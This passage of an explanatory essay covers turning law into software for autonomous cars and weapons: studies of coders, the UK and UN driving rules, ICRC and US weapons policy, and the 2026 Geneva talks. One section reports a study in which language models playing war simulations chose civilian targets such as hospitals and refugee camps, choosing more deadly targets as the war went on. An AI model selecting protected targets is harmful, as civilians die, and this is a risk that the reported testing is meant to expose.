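Other differences could change the outcome. The Act lists matters that a court "shall" have regard to when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Only two of the three coders wrote these as duties. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term, while another kept them apart. An Australian court had considered the two separately, so the single term could make the program depart from the law.

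Similarity also doesn't measure accuracy, since three coders can all make the same mistake. A better test would run each coder's program on the same facts and compare its conclusions with decided cases, but Witt and colleagues did only a little of this. They acknowledge that three people are too few for general conclusions, and that the two weeks can't be compared directly because the coders worked on different sections.

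The coders marked vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgement", with an asterisk to show that a human had to interpret them. This works for a program that advises people, but not for a car about to crash. The coders also couldn't ask a judge in advance what such a phrase meant, because Australian courts rule only on real disputes.

Mistakes in such programs can do a lot of damage. Witt and colleagues cite robodebt, an Australian system that checked welfare payments automatically. Legal errors in the system led the government to demand repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people didn't owe. The resulting settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

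### Two hours a page

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (2025). They held a workshop to teach defeasible deontic logic to 30 people, 23 of whom had legal training. Only 14 could then encode a text accurately. These 14 encoded seven texts from Italian criminal and private law, along with short stories to which the law applied. A separate group of five technical experts ran the stories through reasoning software and compared the results with the expected legal outcomes.

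The average error rate was 6 per cent, and the coders corrected most mistakes almost immediately. They needed about 4 seconds for each character of legal text, or about two hours a page. The averages ranged from 1.8 to 5.9 seconds, or from 54 minutes to almost three hours a page. At the average speed, encoding the Italian criminal code would take 485 hours, or more than 2,800 hours including test cases, which isn't much for a government or a large carmaker.

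However, the error rate excludes the 16 people who did not get past the first stage. The same group encoded both the laws and the stories, so its members could keep their terms consistent. Cristani and colleagues expect more errors if different people do the two jobs. In a weapon or a car, a sensor program would supply the facts, and the people who build it may never meet those who encode the law.

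One of the Italian texts was the article on homicide, which sets a minimum sentence of 21 years, or life if the killer used poison or planned the killing in advance. In the test story, Mario has put up with his brother Alberto's abuse for years and finally poisons him with arsenic. The coder wrote a rule that looks roughly like this:

Mario buys arsenic, Mario poisons Alberto ⇒ premeditation

The software then correctly derived a life sentence. But the coder had already decided that buying and using the arsenic amounted to premeditation, the sort of question a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would argue about in court. A defence lawyer would probably have started with Alberto's mistreatment of Mario, which the coder also entered as a fact, but none of the published rules used it.

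### A complete specification or a convincing argument

Engineers and lawyers make different mistakes partly because they need different things from a rule. An engineer needs a specification that gives an output for every combination of inputs, because the program will do something in every case. If the specification has a gap, the engineer fills it with a guess or leaves the program to its default behavior.

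A lawyer usually starts with one case and looks for a reading of the law that fits it and that a judge would accept. According to Witt and colleagues, Australian courts expect lawyers to read the words of the provision, then the rest of the Act, and then consider what parliament wanted to achieve. If the meaning is still unclear, lawyers may use traditional rules of interpretation, such as the presumption that a law doesn't apply to past events. Finally they reread the provision, which may now appear to mean something different. The result is an argument about what the provision means, and the lawyer can leave cases the argument doesn't cover until they arise.

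Escher and colleagues observed these habits directly. The programmers spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law, and the law students spent 31. The programmers searched for single words, which led two teams to use a definition from disability law. One programmer said the statute already had "a bunch of, like, if-statements built into it". The programmers regarded mistakes as bugs that testing would remove. The law students searched for judgments and checked whether later courts had overruled them. They regarded the program as a simplified version of the law and wanted a person to check its results, but only one law student asked their partner how the code worked.

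Each approach works well in its own profession. Testing removes bugs if the tester knows the right answer. Judges avoid many mistakes by declining to rule on cases that haven't come up yet.

Suppose a lawyer writes an instruction for a security robot: "Warn the intruder before using force, where feasible." If someone gets hurt, the lawyer can argue about whether a warning was feasible. The engineer has to know how loud the warning should be, how long the robot should wait, and what it should do if the loudspeaker fails. An engineer who doesn't ask might write a program that sends a command to the loudspeaker, waits two seconds and then uses force, whether or not anyone could hear the warning. The lawyer might then approve the program because its description includes the word "warning".

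The law students made the hardship test more rigid than the courts had because of what they believed about computers, so the difference between the professions is not simply that engineers are rigid and lawyers are flexible. Both teams that got the list of debts right had someone who looked beyond their usual job. In one, a law student learned how the code worked, and in the other, a programmer checked how the law worked.

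### From debts to lethal force

None of these studies asked anyone to encode when killing is justified. The closest published example, the Italian homicide article, covers circumstances that make a killing worse but leaves out self-defence and necessity. As written, it would treat someone who killed an attacker in self-defence as a murderer. Companies that make weapons and cars employ experienced engineers and test their products for years, so the error rates of students working for one afternoon are a poor guide to theirs. The kinds of mistakes people made in the studies are more likely to recur in industry.

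A flowchart that ends at the first "yes" would be dangerous in a weapon. It might permit an attack once a person is identified as an enemy soldier, without checking whether the soldier is wounded or surrendering. Testing every combination of answers would catch this. Five yes-or-no questions have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which a military lawyer could go through in a day. In the bankruptcy experiment, the law students mostly left the testing to the programmers, who didn't know which results were wrong.

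Programmers could also disagree about what counts as one attack, as they did about what counts as one speeding offence. Two programs given the same sensor data could produce opposite results on proportionality if one evaluates each strike separately and the other evaluates the whole operation.

The habit of replacing a vague condition with a narrower, measurable one could save lives or endanger them, depending on whether the condition permits killing or protects someone. An engineer might replace "imminent threat", which permits killing, with "a gun pointed at someone", and the robot would then shoot less often than the law allows. But if the engineer replaces "surrendering", which protects a soldier, with "both hands raised and empty", the weapon could kill a soldier who has a broken arm and can raise only one hand. A reviewer should therefore check whether each simplified condition makes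 the machine kill more people or fewer.

Most of the programmers who worked without a lawyer left "undue hardship" for the user to interpret. A weapon could similarly prompt its operator to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. This could be reasonable because it leaves the judgement to a person, but the operator would need enough time and information to make it. An operator with ten seconds and a blurred image might be no more able to judge excessive harm than a debtor who has never heard of the courts' test is to judge undue hardship.

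### Letting people or language models judge

Leaving a standard to human judgement doesn't guarantee consistent results either. In an experiment that Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues published in 2020, academic and military experts often disagreed about which hypothetical attacks were proportionate. If testers compared a weapon's software with the judgement of experts, the result would therefore depend on which experts they asked.

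A language model can also apply a standard without anyone first turning it into a formula. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 choose targets. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries in an air war that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on 15 kinds of target. Five kinds were military, such as an airbase; five were civilian, such as a hospital or a refugee camp; and five were "dual-use" (used by both civilians and armed forces), such as a bridge or a power station.

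Each model played 30 simulations, 10 each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target | Civilian targets per simulation | Dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Each simulation had 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of its actions. But these targets included refugee camps and hospitals, which an army may almost never attack. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models whose numbers of civilian targets differed by more than chance would likely explain. The region made no clear difference to how often the models chose civilian targets.

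Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. The numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The idea comes from the non-combatant casualty value, which American officers use to decide who must approve a strike. The average for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test limited to one decision at the start of a war would miss this increase.

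The simulations test distinction better than proportionality. The targets had no score for military advantage, so nobody can tell whether 30 expected deaths at a railway station would have been excessive. "Dual-use" isn't a legal category. Legally, a bridge either is a military objective or isn't, and a model choosing from a fixed list had little information to tell which.

Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack. No human officers played the same simulations, so it's unclear whether people would have chosen fewer civilian targets. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their results don't reliably predict how current models would behave.

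In another 2025 test, Mavi and colleagues gave language models unlawful orders to attack and measured how often the models refused. Drinkall considers such refusals useful but insufficient. A model might well refuse a direct order to bomb a hospital and still choose the hospital from a list of 30 options on the twelfth turn of a war that is going badly.

Like a program, a language model produces an output for every situation, and like a lawyer, it can produce an argument for that output. The models in Drinkall's simulations gave reasons for their choices, though the study didn't analyse those reasons. But the same model chose a civilian target in some simulations and not in others. By contrast, although the 52 speeding programs disagreed with each other, an inspector could rerun any one of them on the same drive and would expect the same number of tickets. A tester has to run many simulations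 to find out how often a language model selects a hospital as a target, and even 30 could easily miss something that happens in one simulation in a hundred.

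## Who sets the rule and who checks it

Two careful programmers can turn the same legal text into programs that give different results, so a machine's behaviour depends on whose version it runs. Santoni de Sio wanted a public authority to choose the rules for unavoidable crashes, and the German parliament has settled part of that question by statute. Most other attempts to regulate these machines set a required level of safety, limit where and how a machine may operate, or keep a person responsible for the judgement, without specifying the rule itself.

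| Approach | What the machine or its maker must supply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Results as good as a careful driver's | Evidence that crashes are rare enough | A government regulator |
| Limits on use | A clock, a position, a count of strikes and a narrow target profile | The user, and investigators afterwards |
| Human judgement required by policy | Displays and controls that operators understand | Senior officials of the same armed forces |
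| Legal review before use | Behaviour predictable enough to test | The state that wants the weapon |
| Legal permission checked before each act | A verifiable identity and a record of decisions | Software, backed by a registry and the courts |

### As safe as a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car that can drive itself "safely and legally", and requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles explaining what counts as safe. The Act doesn't specify when a car must brake or whom it may hit, but the principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that these cars make Britain's roads safer.

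British courts already know the careful and competent driver, because the offence of careless driving consists of falling below that driver's standard. But a court applies the standard to one manoeuvre at a time, while a regulator has to apply it to a fleet. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or 5 deaths per billion miles. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 5 per billion would therefore take

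3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million miles

without a single death. Even that would only match the average, which includes drunk and reckless drivers. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the fleet would need 1.2 billion miles. Nobody keeps separate statistics for careful drivers, so the regulator has to estimate their rate or rely on simulations and less serious crashes.

The standard lets engineers choose how the car drives, so they don't have to encode every traffic rule. But it doesn't settle the hard choices, because a careful driver has no established way of choosing whether to hit two pedestrians or one bystander. A fleet that cut total deaths from 100 to 60 could also meet both aims even if cyclist deaths rose from 10 to 15, unless the statement of principles also limits how a car may shift risk from one group to another.

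The Department for Transport gathered evidence on the statement between June and September 2025, and at that time planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, each authorised car has a company that is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, inspectors can investigate crashes, and withholding safety information can be a crime. A person who sits behind the wheel while the car drives itself is generally not criminally responsible for its driving.

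### A careful driver in numbers

A United Nations forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles has put numbers on careful driving. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

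*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The first term assumes braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. For a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The regulation's guidance also includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 to start braking. The model helps testers decide which collisions a car could not reasonably have avoided. A program can follow this rule exactly, and the rule exists because government experts were willing to choose the numbers. They could do so partly because the setting is simple, a motorway with no pedestrians or cyclists.

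City streets are too varied for many formulas of this kind. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the forum, which had scheduled a vote for June. The draft again uses a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. It relies mainly on evidence. The maker has to explain why its system is safe, let auditors inspect how it manages safety, pass tests, and report incidents once the cars are on the road. The regulator therefore assesses the maker's argument that the system is safe rather than comparing its code with a list of rules.

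### Limits in place of judgement

Before a war, an army can't collect evidence about a weapon comparable to the safety record a fleet of cars can build up over millions of ordinary trips. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would leave fewer decisions to the weapon. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot predict, and restrict all others.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording for the ban on targeting people, which would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. An engineer can work with this wording because it concerns the weapon's inputs. The program never has to determine whether someone is a fighter, since no person may be a target. A weapon that recognises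 tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have people inside.

Another draft clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC explains why with the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. The bus may be a lawful target when a commander activates the weapon but a civilian object again by the time the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change status, although one displayed as a monument would still match the weapon's target profile.

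Limits on area and duration work differently, by reducing the number of situations that the commander has to foresee. Suppose civilian vehicles that could trigger a weapon by mistake turn up at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches an area *A* for a time *T* will meet about

λ × *A* × *T*

of them. With an invented rate of 0.01, a weapon that searches 4 km² for half an hour will meet 0.02 on average, so the chance of meeting even one is about 2 per cent. A weapon that searches 100 km² for a day will meet 24. The software is identical in both cases. A cap of two strikes would also limit the damage from an error, however wrong the commander's estimate of λ turned out to be.

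A weapon can enforce these limits with a clock, a satellite position and a counter. It can't enforce the ICRC's further condition that no civilians or civilian objects be present, so the user has to establish that. The ICRC also wants a human to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

States have put such requirements into treaties before. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which detects and engages a single object and can deactivate itself. An inspector could check most of these requirements by examining the weapon on a workbench.

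The ICRC's limits would rule out many lawful attacks, such as one on a house the enemy uses as a headquarters. They would also ban Wood's small drone, which kills fewer civilians in the command centre than a bomb does. The ICRC answers that it's hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk breaking the law, and that police forces or criminals could acquire them too. Whether these risks justify banning the drone depends on how often such weapons would operate in a single building full of soldiers rather than in a street.

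### Human judgement by directive

The United States has no statute on when an autonomous weapon may fire. Its main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a revision of a directive first issued in 2012. The revised directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of such weapons across the armed forces.

The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. "Appropriate" is a standard, and American officials have deliberately kept it flexible, so that a ship's missile interceptor can fire much faster than a person could approve each shot. The human judgement may then consist of deciding to switch the interceptor on.

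Other requirements are more concrete, and an engineer can build to them. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and their training must cover what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. The software and hardware must also pass tests. None of these requirements determines how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a target such as a radar.

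Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before use. The directive includes a flow chart to identify them and exempts several kinds of supervised defensive system. According to the news site Breaking Defense, the Pentagon had said earlier that no weapon had been required to go through this review. Either no proposal had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary in the AGORA database of AI legislation.

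A policy is also easier to change than a treaty. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition needs updating because the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. This extension would be sensible if the software selects the target and the drone only delivers the explosive.

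A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect its troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Coons and Reed (2026), would write requirements for review and verification into statute. The Pentagon could then no longer drop them on its own, though the bill also sets a policy of "maximizing autonomy".

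### Reviewing a weapon that learns

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. The United States reviews its weapons too, as a matter of policy.

The reviewer of a rifle needs to know roughly what the bullet does to a body, while the reviewer of an autonomous weapon also has to know what it will fire at in its expected conditions of use. The ICRC therefore considers a review possible only if people can understand, predict and explain how the weapon works.

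The calculation for car fleets also applies to weapons. If a weapon goes through 3,000 realistic trials without attacking a protected object, its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 in those conditions. That result holds only for the version tested, so a weapon that changes its target recognition every night would need another 3,000 trials after each change. The ICRC says that a state must repeat the review whenever learning affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets, and the American directive requires new tests after such changes. Lundgren and Wood conclude that weapons that learn during use almost certainly can't go through the testing that armed forces require.

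This objection doesn't apply to a program that learned from a million images and then stopped learning. Testers can run that program as often as they like. The ICRC is more sceptical. It lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and makes no exception for programs that have stopped learning. Its concern is reasonable, since test results may not hold in battle, but this problem also affects hand-written target profiles, and it is a reason to limit where the weapon operates.

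The larger weakness of weapons reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons. No international body inspects the results, and most states don't publish them. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. It adds that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, so an honest reviewer in one country could approve a weapon that an honest reviewer in another would reject.

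### Permission that travels with the machine

A reviewer examines a weapon months or years before it fires, and a court rules on its use long afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a machine's legal authority at the moment it acts. The paper covers AI systems in general and focuses on those that do business for companies, but its definition includes autonomous vehicles and weapons.

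When one program contacts another, existing protocols can establish that the first program exists and has technical permission to connect. They don't establish who is legally responsible for it, what authority it acts under, or whether somebody validly granted that authority.

The proposed design has three main parts:

- **A registry** lists each AI system as a legal object and links it to at least one person or organisation that the law can hold responsible.
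- **A smart legal instrument**, a legal document that software can evaluate, sets out what the system may do. Cryptography ties it to the system.
- **A check at runtime** compares each act with the instrument before allowing it. A clause in the instrument can bring in the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment.

The responsible person can also revoke the system's authority. In the defence section, a mission plan becomes a smart legal instrument, and the chain of command includes an accountable officer.

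A commander might order a weapon to destroy a radar tonight unless its software predicts more than one civilian death. Under this design, the order could be a permission that names the officer, the radar, the area, the limit of one civilian death and an expiry time. If headquarters cancelled the air raid, it would revoke the permission. The revocation would not arrive if the enemy was jamming the radio, so a careful officer would make the permission expire after perhaps twenty minutes unless someone renewed it. Afterwards, an investigator could see who had authorised the strike and which conditions the software had checked.

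Arkin's governor also checked each attack against stored constraints. Blycha and colleagues add a record of whose constraints they are and whether they still apply. That would help establish responsibility, which is often unclear when several companies and officers have contributed to one machine, but it doesn't help with the content of the rule. Their design separates clauses that software can evaluate mechanically, such as the limit of one death, from clauses that depend on meaning, such as a ban on "excessive" harm. Somebody would still have to decide how the software should interpret "excessive".

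The proposal is also at an early stage. Blycha and colleagues say its limits include the drafting of the instruments, participants outside the system and defence use. They leave a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks and practical testing for later. The analysis of attacks would have to come first for a weapon, because an enemy would have strong reasons to forge a permission or block a renewal. The idea is more practical for driverless cars, since regulators already keep registers of vehicles and can withdraw a car's authorisation.

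### Five days in Geneva

Only a treaty could apply the same limits to several armies. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft "set of elements" for an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

The draft that the ICRC commented on in August 2026 would have banned weapons whose effects a user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also had detailed provisions on human control and on testing in realistic conditions. The experts had already removed a provision limiting targets to those that are military by nature, and the draft didn't ban targeting people. The ICRC still considered it good enough to start negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready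 to negotiate from it.

The experts agreed to define autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition covers almost any system that shoots down missiles, because the debris can kill someone.

The member states met in Geneva in November for a review conference. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday, all its main provisions were in dispute. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".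 By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The result is a mandate for the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

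The main positions, as Jurist reports them, differ over whether existing law is enough:

- **Russia** argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- **The United States** preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions. In earlier years its delegations had also argued that existing law provides a suitable framework.
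- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the states seeking a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the drafters of existing law had not designed it for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
- **The Red Cross** takes a middle position on the law itself. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC accepts that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons but says that it "does not provide all the answers". After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

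The law of war applies to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, as Russia says, but it is not complete enough to program. Each army that relies on existing law will fill the gaps with its own numbers, probably in secret. Voluntary norms, which the United States prefers, have a similar result, and the 90-day order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 shows how quickly a government can revise its own policy.

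The Red Cross proposals wouldn't supply those numbers either, but they would make most of them unnecessary by keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians. This is a stronger argument for the treaty than the claim that existing law doesn't cover such weapons.

Løvold expects states that want binding rules to look for them outside the Convention. States did this with landmines. Members of the Convention restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, and a year later most states adopted a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined. The number of mine victims still fell greatly, although the ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up such mines before their potential enemies do.
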